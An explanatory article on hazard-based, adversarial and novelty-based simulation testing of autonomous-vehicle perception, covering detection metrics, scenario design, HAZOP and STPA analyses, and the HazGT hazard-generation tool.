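# Hazard-Based, Adversarial and Novelty-Based Simulation Testing of Autonomous Vehicle Perception

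## The perception system, the simulator and the test scenario

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle. Its perception system turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a list of the objects, lanes and free space around the car. The later stages work from that list, so if a pedestrian is missing from it, the software plans a path as though the pedestrian were not there.

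Developers look for such failures mostly in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) notes that road testing alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. Road testing also exposes other road users to the failures it is meant to find. A simulator can repeat a dangerous moment as often as needed, but it cannot run every combination of weather, light and traffic, so testers need a way to choose. Hazard-based testing uses conditions that people know or have reasoned to be dangerous. Adversarial testing uses optimisation to find failures, and novelty-based testing looks for situations unlike those already tried.

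### From a camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a car is driving down a city street at 50 km/h, at dusk, in the rain. A pedestrian steps off the kerb some way ahead, and the front camera records a frame.

A detector, usually a deep neural network, processes the frame and returns bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Detectors tend to produce several overlapping boxes for one person, so a step called non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. The software then drops every box whose confidence is below a fixed threshold. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes how rain and poor light shift a network's confidence, so that it can be too high for a wrong detection or too low for a correct one. If a correct box's score falls below the threshold, the software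 drops that box too.

A single frame does not show where the pedestrian is heading, so a tracker links detections from frame to frame and estimates position and speed. Detectors sometimes report objects that do not exist, so trackers apply stricter rules to new objects. The tracker described in *aUToTrack* (2019) puts every new object through a trial period, during which it deletes the object after one missed frame. After the trial, it deletes the object only after five missed frames in a row. The system in *The missing link* (2021) runs its lidar detector ten times a second and loses an object only after nine consecutive misses. The effect of a detection error therefore depends heavily on when it occurs. A short dropout on an established track does little harm, but if the detector finds the pedestrian only in every second frame, the *aUToTrack* tracker would delete her during the trial period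 every time.

A prediction step estimates where the tracked objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering and braking commands. Some systems merge the whole chain into one "end-to-end" network that maps sensor data directly to commands (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*). These networks may have no object list to inspect, which makes it harder to test perception by itself.

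All this takes time, and the car keeps moving. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculate how far ahead an emergency brake needs to have its pedestrian:

distance = v · t + v² / (2μg) + 6 m

v is the speed, t the processing time, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the gravitational acceleration. The six metres consist of a two-metre safety margin and the four metres from the rear axle to the front of the car. With a processing time of 0.4 seconds and a μ of 0.3 for a slippery road, they calculate 22 metres at 30 km/h. At 50 km/h the same formula gives about 44 metres, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed. At that speed and ten frames a second, each extra frame of delay adds 1.4 metres.

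### Counting the errors

To score a detector, a tester needs the ground truth, a correct list of what was in the scene. Testers usually judge whether a detection matches a real object by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the detected and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The IoU required for a match varies by benchmark. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 for Pascal VOC and 0.7 for KITTI, a widely used set of recorded drives.

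A true positive is a detection that matches a real object of the right class. A false positive is a detection that matches nothing, or that matches an object some other box has already claimed. A false negative is a real object that no detection matches. Two ratios follow:

- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

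Suppose a scene holds ten road users and the detector returns eight boxes, seven of them correct. Precision is 7/8, or 87.5%, and recall is 7/10, or 70%. A false negative is the obvious danger for the pedestrian in the rain, but false positives are also dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for an object that isn't there may be hit from behind.

If the developer lowers the confidence threshold, the detector reports more real pedestrians but also more phantoms, which raises recall and tends to lower precision. The average precision for one class of object is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these areas over all classes, and *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) describes it as the primary summary figure for object detection.

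mAP is convenient but a poor guide to safety. It gives a parked van eighty metres away the same weight as a van about to pull out, and Volk and colleagues object that such metrics leave out speed, distance and the likely damage of a collision. Benchmarks can make this worse by excluding people. The standard subset of CityPersons, a pedestrian dataset, selects people by their visibility and height in pixels, and Feifel and colleagues show that this filter can exclude someone standing right in front of the car. A per-frame average also doesn't distinguish nine scattered misses, which a tracker would bridge, from nine consecutive misses of the same person.

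### Scenarios, loops and oracles

Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. If the ODD excludes heavy rain, a failure in heavy rain is a different kind of finding from a failure inside the ODD. The ODD limits which scenarios are included but doesn't specify how often each one occurs. An operational profile is a probability distribution over those scenarios.

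A scenario is a driving situation unfolding over time. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, use three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words: "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car at dusk in rain". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and only then can a simulator run it. (Some authors add a fourth, "abstract" level for machine-readable descriptions that still lack numbers.)

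The crossing at dusk, with the car's speed fixed at 50 km/h, is a logical scenario with five parameters. Their ranges are illustrative, but the survey by Zhong and colleagues lists earlier tests that varied rain, sun angle, clothing colour, pedestrian speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to move.

| Parameter | Range | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 to 20 mm per hour | contrast, drops on the lens, tyre grip |
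| Sun height | 6° below to 10° above the horizon | brightness and glare |
| Clothing reflectance | 0.05 (near black) to 0.8 (near white) | contrast between pedestrian and background |
| Pedestrian speed | 0.5 to 2.5 m/s | time spent in the car's path |
| Distance at which the pedestrian appears | 15 to 80 m | time left to detect and brake |

A tester can use this scenario in two ways. In open-loop testing, the detector processes a fixed set of images and the tester scores its output. In closed-loop testing, the car acts on the detector's output, and its movement changes the next image. If the car brakes late, the pedestrian appears larger in the next frame, which may make her easier to detect, but perhaps too late for the car to stop. Open-loop tests are easy to run and need no vehicle model, but they cannot show what an error leads to. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report evidence that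 offline and online evaluations can identify different inputs as causing failures. Recorded drives are hard to use in closed-loop tests because the recording no longer matches the car's view once the simulated car leaves the path that the real one took.

Every test needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the system passed. A component-level oracle compares the detector's bounding boxes with the ground truth. A system-level oracle evaluates the whole drive and reports a failure if, for example, the car hit someone, came too close, or let the time to collision fall below a limit.

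For recorded images, people have to draw the true boxes or check boxes drawn by software, which is slow and expensive. A conventional simulator places and moves the pedestrian itself, so it has her exact position, size and speed at every instant and can compute the correct box for any camera. A large part of simulation's appeal for testing perception is that every scene comes with an oracle, even when there are a hundred thousand scenes.

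Even with ground truth from the simulator, testers must decide which failures matter. On the slippery road used in the braking formula, the car travels about 38 metres between the camera frame and standstill, not counting the fixed allowances. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and stays in its path, the car will hit her even with perfect perception. An oracle that counts every collision will report such runs alongside real detection failures, so some of the test methods that Zhong and colleagues reviewed count only collisions the car could have avoided.

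### Where the sensor data come from

Most simulators that produce camera images are built on video game engines. CARLA, an open-source simulator common in research, uses the Unreal Engine, and SVL, a similar simulator, uses Unity. The simulator holds a three-dimensional model of the street and renders it through a virtual camera. Rain and sun height are settings, so the five parameters above are easy to vary one at a time. The images still look rendered. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a simulated image with a real recording side by side and mark differences in overall appearance, the vehicle model, the road markings and the representation of road users. They add that the effect of each difference on a test result needs separate study.

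Neural reconstruction instead starts with a real drive. Software fits a three-dimensional representation to the recorded camera and lidar data, and a neural renderer then produces views from positions that the recording car never occupied. The rendered street looks real because the model learned it from recordings of that street. The method is less flexible, however, because the recording fixes the weather and light. Changing a dry noon to a wet dusk requires a further model, which has its own errors.

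A generative world model is a network trained on driving video that generates the next frames from the previous ones and the car's own actions, without an explicit scene. Testers can use it to generate conditions that nobody recorded. However, a generator that works purely in pixels has no object list, so it doesn't provide an automatic oracle for checking the perception system's output. The tester has to either specify the layout and check that the generated image follows it, or label the image afterwards. Images from both kinds of learned model are still synthetic, even when they look realistic.

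A test can also skip the sensors and pass the simulator's own object list straight to the planner, which removes the need for rendering. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports that an emergency-braking test with a crossing pedestrian ran 1.8 times faster in a simple simulator, with true object positions and simplified vehicle motion, than in CARLA with simulated lidar. But without simulated sensors, the planner works with perfect perception. A perception error model restores some realism by adding misses and position errors to the true list, at rates measured on a real detector.

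Readers of test results need to check which of these set-ups the testers used. Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, tested Apollo, the open-source ADS of the Chinese company Baidu, on a pedestrian crossing. They varied the weather, the time of day and the colours of the people and vehicles. However, their simulator sent Apollo its ground-truth object list, so dark clothes on a rainy night could not make a camera detector miss anyone. The collisions they found are therefore results about the rest of the system, not about pedestrian detection as the title suggests.

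### One search, three scores

Ten values for each of the five parameters make 100,000 concrete scenarios. Ebadi and colleagues needed about ten seconds for each run, so running them all on one machine would take more than eleven days, for one crossing on one street and one version of the software. Three more parameters with ten values each would increase that to over thirty years. They therefore search the parameter space instead of running every scenario.

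Sorokin and colleagues describe testing in terms of four components that fit most of the field: a system under test, a space of scenarios with a valid range for each parameter, an oracle, and a score, which they call a fitness function. The oracle returns pass or fail. The score is a continuous value, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian during the run, so the search can distinguish a near miss from an uneventful drive when both pass.

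The search program draws a first batch of scenarios spread over the space, runs them and scores them. It keeps the best, alters their values a little or mixes the values of two of them, runs the new batch, and then repeats the process. To score a run, Ebadi and colleagues added up the distances between the car and the other road users over the run, then subtracted the length of the car's journey and 1,000 points for every accident. A lower score meant a better test scenario. With a limit of 200 runs, their search found twice as many collisions as random choice did.

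What the program counts as "best" is where hazard-based, adversarial and novelty-based testing part ways. In the crossing at dusk:

- A hazard-based search would take entries from a list of known dangers, such as low sun over a wet road or dark clothing at dusk, and run the crossing with values that produce each of them until it had worked through the list.
- An adversarial search would push all five values, run after run, towards the combination at which the detector loses the pedestrian or the car reaches her before it stops.
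- A novelty-based search would favour runs unlike the earlier ones, for example a slow walker in pale clothes in light drizzle after a long series of dark coats and downpours, whether or not the car brakes in time.

A hazard-based search may score a test only by whether it covers a listed hazard that has no test yet, and many such searches don't adapt to results.

Real tools mix hazard-based, adversarial and novelty-based testing. In *Comprehensively Evaluating the Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles against Hazards*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a hazard-based method to build 70 kinds of "hazard" (triggering conditions, such as heavy rain or drops on the lens) from industrial regulations. Their tool then uses an adversarial method, optimising the parameters of each hazard to make detectors fail. Searches for failure also borrow from novelty-based testing, because an optimiser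 that searches only for failures tends to return the same crash repeatedly with slightly different parameters. Of the 32 works surveyed by Zhong and colleagues, eleven also looked for diverse failures, but they measured diversity in different ways.

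## Hazard-based testing

In hazard-based testing, engineers first work out which conditions could make perception fail and what the vehicle might do as a result, then build test scenarios from that analysis. Most of the techniques they use are older than automated driving and come from fields such as chemical processing. These techniques are awkward to apply to perception because the cause of a failure usually lies outside the vehicle, in the light, the weather or the appearance of another road user.

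### Two meanings of "hazard"

Safety engineers use "hazard" to mean something the vehicle does, such as driving on with a pedestrian in its path, while driving instructors use it to mean something on the road. Learner drivers in several countries must pass a hazard perception test, and Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, report evidence that people who do well in these tests also tend to drive more safely.

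Zhang and colleagues use "hazard" as a driving instructor would, to mean a condition that the vehicle encounters, such as heavy rain or drops on the lens. They point out that regulators in many countries already expect human drivers to cope with hazards, and want perception systems to face comparable tests. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, calls such conditions "difficult environmental conditions", and the safety standard ISO 21448 calls them triggering conditions.

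This difference affects how people read test results. "The system passed 68 of 70 hazards" means that a detector coped with 68 kinds of difficult scene, but a safety engineer could easily take it to mean that only two dangerous behaviours remain. The two counts also have no fixed ratio. Low sun can hide a pedestrian, so that the car doesn't brake, or it can cause a reflection inside the lens that the detector registers as an object, so that the car brakes unnecessarily. This one triggering condition can lead to two system hazards, each of which has many other possible triggers.

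### From low sun to a collision

ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by the limits of a design. *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes SOTIF problems as those that arise because the intended function or its implementation is insufficient. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults, such as a camera that stops sending frames.

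A clean lens facing a low sun is a hard case for anyone used to looking for faults. Suppose that the rain stops during the crossing at dusk and the sun comes out 3° above the horizon, directly behind the pedestrian. The camera works as specified and the software has no bug, but the car may still hit her:

1. The triggering condition is the low sun behind the pedestrian.
2. The functional insufficiency is the camera's limited range of brightness, together with a detector that has rarely seen people lit from behind. The pedestrian appears as a dark patch without detail, and her confidence score drops below the threshold.
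3. The hazardous behaviour is that the car continues at 50 km/h.
4. Harm follows if she is in the car's path and neither she nor anyone in the car reacts in time.

Replacing the camera with an identical one would not solve the problem. The remedy depends on where the insufficiency lies. If the specification never required the system to detect people against a low sun, the specification needs to change. If it did, the developer needs a better camera, more training images of backlit people, or a second sensor that doesn't depend on sunlight. The developer could also exclude low sun from the ODD, but the car would then have to stop driving on many clear mornings and evenings.

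In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) divide the perception part of this chain into smaller steps. First, something in the environment degrades the signal that reaches the sensor. The raw data then get worse, features of the target disappear, and the recognition algorithm makes an error. They also describe a different pattern, in which the sensor records a good image but the target is hard to recognise because it resembles the background or something hides part of it. Their example is the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the camera system did not recognise a white trailer against a bright sky.

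Xing and colleagues use the term "triggering condition" only for factors that lead to both a perception error and a system hazard. By that definition, low sun is a triggering condition only for some cars. A car that brakes whenever its lidar detects a person-sized object may drive safely into a low sun even when its camera is blinded. A general catalogue of difficult conditions therefore lists candidate triggering conditions, which the tester still has to try on a particular system.

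### Guide words for a camera

One way to derive such a list is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that the chemical industry used early on. Analysts divide a system into parts, name the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with a set of guide words such as "no", "more" and "other than". For a pipe, combining "no" with "flow" gives "no flow", and the analysts ask what could cause that and what would follow.

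In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They wanted a way to choose test images, since there are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels and no dataset can sample them evenly. They preferred HAZOP to fault trees and failure-mode analysis because it works when analysts initially know little about the system, and because its guide words prompt ideas.

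Their model describes how information travels from the scene to the algorithm. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or rain, meets objects and enters the camera, which turns it into data for the algorithm. They define a hazard as any circumstance that causes information to be lost along the way. They split the camera into optics and electronics and added a location for the interaction of several objects, which gave seven locations with a total of 52 parameters. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the analysts ended up with 947 entries. According to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer vision experts worked on the analysis over the course of a year.

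Here is how a few of the guide words apply to the crossing at dusk.

| Guide word | Location | Deviation | In the crossing at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Light source | The light is stronger than expected | Low sun overexposes part of the image |
| Other than | Light source | The light has a different spectrum | Orange street lamps change the colour of the pedestrian's coat |
| More | Medium | The air contains more particles than expected | Heavy rain lowers the contrast |
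| No | Object | A surface reflects no light | A black coat merges with a dark hedge |
| Part of | Several objects | One object hides part of another | A parked car covers the pedestrian's legs |
| More | Camera | The exposure lasts longer than expected | The moving pedestrian is blurred |

The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has several rows that cover low sun. One combines the location "light sources", the parameter "position" and the guide word "in front of". Its meaning is that the light source is part of the scene, the consequence is that it is directly visible to the camera, and the risk is overexposure of parts of the image. Neighbouring rows cover reflections in the optics, false rays, and blooming, where bright light spills into nearby pixels.

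To turn this entry into a test, the tester sets the sun's height to 3° and puts the sun behind the pedestrian as seen from the car. The five parameters used so far for the crossing include the sun's height but not its direction, so a search over them would leave the sun wherever the simulator placed it and might never put it behind her. The checklist therefore reveals a missing parameter that searching over the existing five could not. Adding that parameter with ten possible directions increases the number of concrete scenarios from 100,000 to a million.

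The black coat comes from the location "object", the parameter "reflectance" and the guide word "no". Zendel and colleagues illustrate "no" with a surface that reflects no light. In the crossing, a coat with a reflectance of 0.05 reflects a twentieth of the dim light at dusk. The pixels inside the pedestrian's outline then look much like those of the hedge behind her, and the detector has no edge to work with. A suitable test sets the reflectance to 0.05 and the sun to 4° below the horizon, and places something dark behind her. The braking formula gives about 44 metres for a slippery road at 50 km/h, so the tester could start her further away than that and pass the detector only if it reports her before the car is 44 metres away.

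Combining two checklist entries doesn't necessarily make a test harder. If the sun is behind a pedestrian, for example, a black coat may make her easier to detect because it stands out against the bright sky. The checklist identifies single deviations worth testing but gives little guidance on how they interact.

Zendel and colleagues tested whether the checklist entries describe real difficulties for stereo matching, which estimates distance by finding the same point in the images of two cameras. They marked where the entries occurred in the KITTI dataset and two editions of Middlebury, an indoor dataset. Six popular algorithms performed clearly worse at those places than on average. This is decent evidence that the analysts had identified hazards that matter, although it comes from older stereo algorithms and not from the neural detectors in today's cars.

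### Working back from the brakes

A HAZOP of the camera starts with light and works forward, and an analyst may spend weeks on deviations that never affect how the car drives. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts at the other end. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers and the commands they give, and asks how each command could be dangerous. For the command "brake" in the crossing, there are four standard possibilities:

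- The car doesn't brake although the pedestrian is in its path.
- The car brakes hard although nobody is there, with a van close behind.
- The car brakes too late.
- The car starts to brake and releases the brakes before she has left its path.

For each of these, the analyst looks for reasons the controller might do it. A planner could release the brakes because the pedestrian has disappeared from the object list, which could happen if she walked in front of the low sun and the tracker dropped her after several missed frames. A guide-word study of single images could easily miss this case, because the detector had found her at first.

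When an STPA reaches perception, the analyst usually has to answer a question such as "why might the object list be wrong?", which requires some knowledge of optics and detectors. STPA therefore works well with a list of triggering conditions. Xing and colleagues combined the two. An earlier STPA of their vehicle had found 16 hazardous events, and they picked two for testing: failing to brake for a pedestrian and failing to steer around an obstacle. They then inserted triggering conditions into each.

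### Eighty-seven conditions for a road sweeper

The triggering conditions came from an ontology, a formal description of concepts, their properties and the relations between them. One part covers the environment, and separates objects that the vehicle has to recognise, such as pedestrians and kerbs, from clutter it should ignore, such as leaves, and from conditions that change the whole scene, such as rain and daylight. Another part covers the stages of perception, from emitting a laser pulse to classifying and tracking a target.

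The ontology's relations generate many of the less obvious entries. Rain can cover a road surface and sunlight can illuminate it, so one entry is a wet road that reflects the sun like a mirror. A pedestrian can carry something, such as an umbrella that hides the head. One object can resemble another, as when a billboard shows a picture of a person.

The analyst then makes a table of one object's properties against the perception stages it affects, and assumes the worst plausible value for each property. For a movable obstacle and a lidar, the worst surface material reflects almost no light. Xing and colleagues gave this material the strongest negative mark for the intensity of the returning signal and a weak negative mark for the number of returns. Finally, the analyst puts each condition into one of four classes for how likely its worst case is and one of four for how serious the perception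 failure would be.

The vehicle in the study was an automated road sweeper with one front camera and two lidars, built for parks, campuses and similar places. The camera recognised pedestrians and cyclists, the lidars detected kerbs and other obstacles, and the software did not fuse their data. Xing and colleagues derived 87 triggering conditions from seven sources in the environment, including pedestrians, rain and litter. They chose 20 and staged them with real objects on a campus road.

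| Effect on the sweeper | Number of conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or near collision | 2 | Water drops on the lidar |
| Wrong classification and a risky manoeuvre | 6 | Low sun behind a pedestrian; leaves over the camera; a squatting pedestrian |
| Hesitation before braking | 5 | Water drops on the camera; an umbrella hiding the head |
| Unintended behaviour without danger | 2 | A billboard with a picture of a person; a pile of rubbish |
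| No such effect | 5 | A street lamp behind a pedestrian at night; leaves over the lidar |

Eight conditions thus led to risky behaviour. The text describes the two most serious cases as collisions, but the results table lists them as near collisions in which the safety driver intervened. The text also attributes one of them to a thin rod sticking out into the road, while the tables point to a dark cloth covering the kerb.

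The low-sun case shows the value of testing the whole vehicle. The camera did not recognise the pedestrian, but the lidar still detected something, which the software treated as a stationary obstacle. The sweeper therefore steered around the person, which is dangerous if the person moves. It should have stopped and waited. An open-loop test of the camera would have recorded a false negative but not shown how the vehicle would respond. With leaves over the camera, the sweeper kept driving normally because it had no effective way to check whether its sensors were usable. The developer can fix that without changing the detector.

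The analysts had thought leaves on the lidar were worth testing, but the leaves made no difference, while water drops on the same sensor were among the worst conditions. Xing and colleagues selected the 20 conditions by hand, so the result of eight out of 20 can't be used as an estimate for the other 67. The result also applies only to one slow vehicle with a 16-channel lidar mounted low to see kerbs.

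Physical tests that use real leaves and umbrellas can cover only a limited number of variations. A functional scenario such as "a strong sunlight behind the pedestrian at nightfall" contains no numbers, and Xing and colleagues describe quantifying such scenarios as an open problem. Testers who use a simulator have to solve this problem, because the program needs a value for every condition before it can draw the scene.

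### HazGT: seventy conditions with sliders

Zhang and colleagues built their tool, HazGT (Hazards Generation and Testing), around this idea. Each of its 70 conditions is a setting in a simulated street, controlled by a switch or a slider. The simulator's predecessor, *HazSim* (Zhang, Bao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), uses the Unity game engine and has interfaces for perception models and optimisation programs. HazGT runs on both Unity and the Unreal Engine.

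The conditions fall into four categories: weather, traffic participants, road structure and traffic facilities. The dataset published under the same title, Bao's *Comprehensively Evaluating the Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles Against Hazards*, includes a Chinese report on building a library of SOTIF scenarios for connected and automated vehicles, as background on the industrial regulations behind these conditions. Sixteen of the report's pages describe external conditions that limit perception. The report offers guidance for people who write simulators and test procedures, so the list originated outside the research team but has less authority than the word "regulations" suggests.

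HazGT tests the detector by itself, with a component-level oracle that counts missed and phantom objects. No simulated car brakes or steers, so the results cannot show which errors would have led to a collision.

The experiments used two standard detectors. YOLOv7 detects objects in a single pass over the image, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain objects and then classifies them. Zhang and colleagues chose the test scenes in three ways, each of which provides different information.

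Uniform sampling steps through the range of one condition at a time. Humidity, for example, goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes eleven scenes, while "animals carrying goods" is either on or off. For every condition, the program records the average and maximum numbers of missed and phantom objects. This method shows the effect of a single condition most clearly, because a tester can plot errors against its value and find where the detector starts to fail. It doesn't show what happens when conditions combine.

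Random sampling draws scenes from each category and adds a group with no hazard, which has 5,000 scenes of ten frames each, or 50,000 images. This group provides a baseline. A detector misses some objects even in good weather, so testers need to subtract its errors in dry scenes from its errors in rainy ones to estimate the effect of rain.

The genetic algorithm searches for the worst scenes. As such algorithms usually do, it keeps and mixes the best settings. It tries 20 scenes a round, or 600 over 30 rounds, and the program runs a separate search for each category. The perception reward evaluator runs the detectors, and the files record the reward of each round's best scene, labelled CQS, and its numbers of missed and phantom objects. Zhang and colleagues report that the search is effective at finding errors and that both detectors "have much room to improve" across the conditions.

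A search like this needs limits on the sliders. If heavier rain always causes more errors, the algorithm will push the rain to its maximum, where a human driver might not see anything either. To tell whether such a scene is inside the ODD, the tester has to know the physical value each slider setting represents, in millimetres per hour for rain or metres of visibility for fog.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the randomly sampled test images to ChatGPT4, a general chatbot that accepts images, and found that it performed slightly worse than YOLO. They ran this comparison by hand, and its files store the number of objects ChatGPT4 detected. Comparing totals is more lenient than comparing bounding boxes, because a missed pedestrian and a falsely detected cyclist can cancel out. ChatGPT4 is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

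In a last experiment, they retrained YOLO on images from the simulator and tested it on separate images before and after. They call the hazard images "instrumental for improving perception models". The improvement is unsurprising, since a detector that has seen few raindrops on a lens should benefit from seeing thousands. But the training and test images came from the same simulator, so the retrained detector may have learned how Unity renders raindrops. Only tests on real images of wet lenses can show how much of the improvement carries over to the road.

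### Which conditions to test first

A tester can run all seventy conditions on a detector that processes images in milliseconds, but has to rank them for field tests or for closed-loop runs that take minutes.

Xing and colleagues rank hazards by likelihood and seriousness, using the four classes for each. Low sun would rank high on both. Leaves covering the camera are less likely but equally serious. Experts assign these classes by judgement, so Xing and colleagues recommend collecting driving data with the relevant objects labelled, to replace guesses about likelihood with counts.

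Measured effects are a better basis for the other half of the ranking. The obvious measure is the drop in recall when a tester adds one condition to an otherwise identical scene, but this can understate the effect of delays. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, point out that bad weather and hidden objects delay detection and classification as well as causing errors. Suppose one condition makes the detector miss a tenth of all boxes, scattered evenly, while another leaves recall almost unchanged but delays the first detection of a pedestrian by ten frames. The tracker fills in most of the scattered misses. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, however, the car travels 14 metres during the delay. The second condition is therefore more dangerous, but a ranking by recall would place it below the first.

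A tester who has results from the whole vehicle can rank test runs by how close the vehicle came to an accident. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this for a self-parking car in *Research on Intended Functionality Safety of Scenario-Oriented Automated Valet Parking*. They combined ISO 21448 with STPA, arranged the triggering conditions in layers, and drove a real car through the resulting scenarios. They gave each run three risk values, for distance to collision, time to collision and braking deceleration.

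Jiang and colleagues needed to merge the three values into one score without counting the same thing twice, since a car that comes very close to an obstacle often has little time left as well. They used a weighting method called CRITIC. In its usual form, the weight of indicator j is proportional to

σⱼ · Σₖ (1 − rⱼₖ)

where σⱼ is the spread of the indicator over all scenarios and rⱼₖ is its correlation with indicator k. An indicator gets a large weight if it varies a lot and tells the tester something that the others don't. A second method, TOPSIS, then compares each scenario with an imaginary best case and an imaginary worst case:

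score = d(worst) / (d(worst) + d(best))

Here d is the weighted distance to each case, so a score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad. TOPSIS normally builds the two imaginary cases from the best and worst values among the tested scenarios. The scores can be used to rank which scenarios need attention first, but an unsafe scenario can still score high if the others were worse.

Language models could speed up the earlier step of writing the list. A HAZOP grid suits them well because each cell contains a small, separate question, such as what "late" could mean for a camera's exposure. A model can draft answers for all 884 combinations much faster than a group of experts can. The experts would still have to remove duplicates and physically impossible entries, and someone would have to test the rest, since a quarter of the conditions that Xing and colleagues tried in the field had no adverse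 effect. Because language models learn from what people have written, they should be good at recalling a difficulty from an obscure accident report, but there is less reason to expect them to come up with one that nobody has described.

### What the analysts didn't think of

That limit also applies to human analysts, whose lists contain only what somebody imagined. This is the main objection to hazard-based testing. As for detectors, the precision of a list is the share of its entries that cause trouble, and its recall is the share of all troublesome conditions that it includes. For the sweeper, 15 of the 20 tested conditions had an effect, a precision of 75% for that hand-picked sample. The stereo experiment by Zendel and colleagues is also evidence of precision. Neither result measures recall, because nobody has a complete list to compare with.

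Guide words and ontologies help analysts consider conditions they would not have thought of on their own, but only within the model the analysts drew. The CV-HAZOP analysis traced the path of light into a camera, and Zendel (2023) later added lidar in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*. The camera list also grew, and *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* reports over 1,000 entries. For the sweeper, Xing and colleagues chose seven sources in the environment, so a condition from any other source could not appear among the 87 they listed.

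Untested combinations of hazards are a bigger gap than hazards missing from the list. Seventy conditions make 2,415 pairs, and the 947 entries of CV-HAZOP make almost 448,000. The Tesla's camera system failed when a white trailer was in front of a bright sky, though each is ordinary on its own. An analyst could have listed both without ever testing them together.

A method biologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate how many entries a list is missing. Suppose two analysts work separately on the same system. One finds 60 conditions, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. If their findings are independent, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. Together they have found 70, so about five are missing. Zendel and colleagues had at least three people cover each location, an arrangement that suits this calculation. But analysts with the same training tend to think of the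 same things, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The result is therefore better treated as a minimum.

Defenders of hazard lists argue that one advantage over a collection of discovered failures is traceability. Arab (2026) describes a framework that generates scenarios for emergency braking, evasive manoeuvres and the protection of pedestrians and cyclists, and links them to the hazards and safety goals from a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). A HARA is the step in ISO 26262 in which engineers list dangerous behaviours, rate them, and set a goal for preventing each. ISO 21448 identifies system hazards in much the same way, so a test for low sun can be linked to the same safety goal as a test for a broken camera. If the low-sun test fails, the developer can see which safety goal is at risk. If the developer later changes the camera, they can use the links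 to find which tests to repeat. Anyone who wants to drop a test has to explain why its condition no longer matters.

The other advantage is that the total number of conditions on the list is known. An outsider can check a claim that 68 of 70 conditions were tested, whereas a count of 300 failures gives no idea of how many remain. But the total depends on how the analyst divides the subject. Rain can be one entry, or it can be split into drizzle, downpour, spray and drops on the lens, and the lists discussed here have 70, 87 and 947 entries for overlapping subjects. The CV-HAZOP checklist also contains rows that only refer to other rows, and a few marked "missing". Percentages from different lists are therefore not comparable, and the entries in one list cannot be assumed to be equally important.

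The reply is convincing for known dangers. A developer has no excuse for not testing low sun behind a pedestrian, which has been on a public checklist since 2015. But the reply doesn't answer the objection about recall. Better lists alone can't answer it either, because the evidence has to come from outside the list, for example from accident reports or from failures that a search program finds without being told where to look. If most of these accidents and failures match an existing entry, the developer has some reason to trust the list. If they repeatedly involve conditions or combinations that nobody wrote down, the developer has to extend the list and run the tests again.

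## Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing uses a search program that can find failures analysts did not list in advance. The program requires only a score for how close the last run came to failure, not a theory of why detectors fail. Because it optimizes only that score, it may return failures that would never happen on a road or that no driver could have prevented.

### Attackers, other drivers and ordinary weather

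Researchers use "adversarial" for three different kinds of test. In the computer-security sense, the adversary is a person who wants the car to fail. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a library of test scenarios for CARLA, includes several attacks of this kind. A digital attack alters the pixels of a camera image or the points of a lidar scan by amounts too small for people to notice. A physical attack puts a printed patch or painted pattern on a real object and has to work from many distances and angles. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants altered examples in the training data, so the detector works normally until a particular trigger appears. All of these attacks test perception directly, although a fooled detector doesn't always lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. Zhong and colleagues object that there is usually no such attacker on the road.

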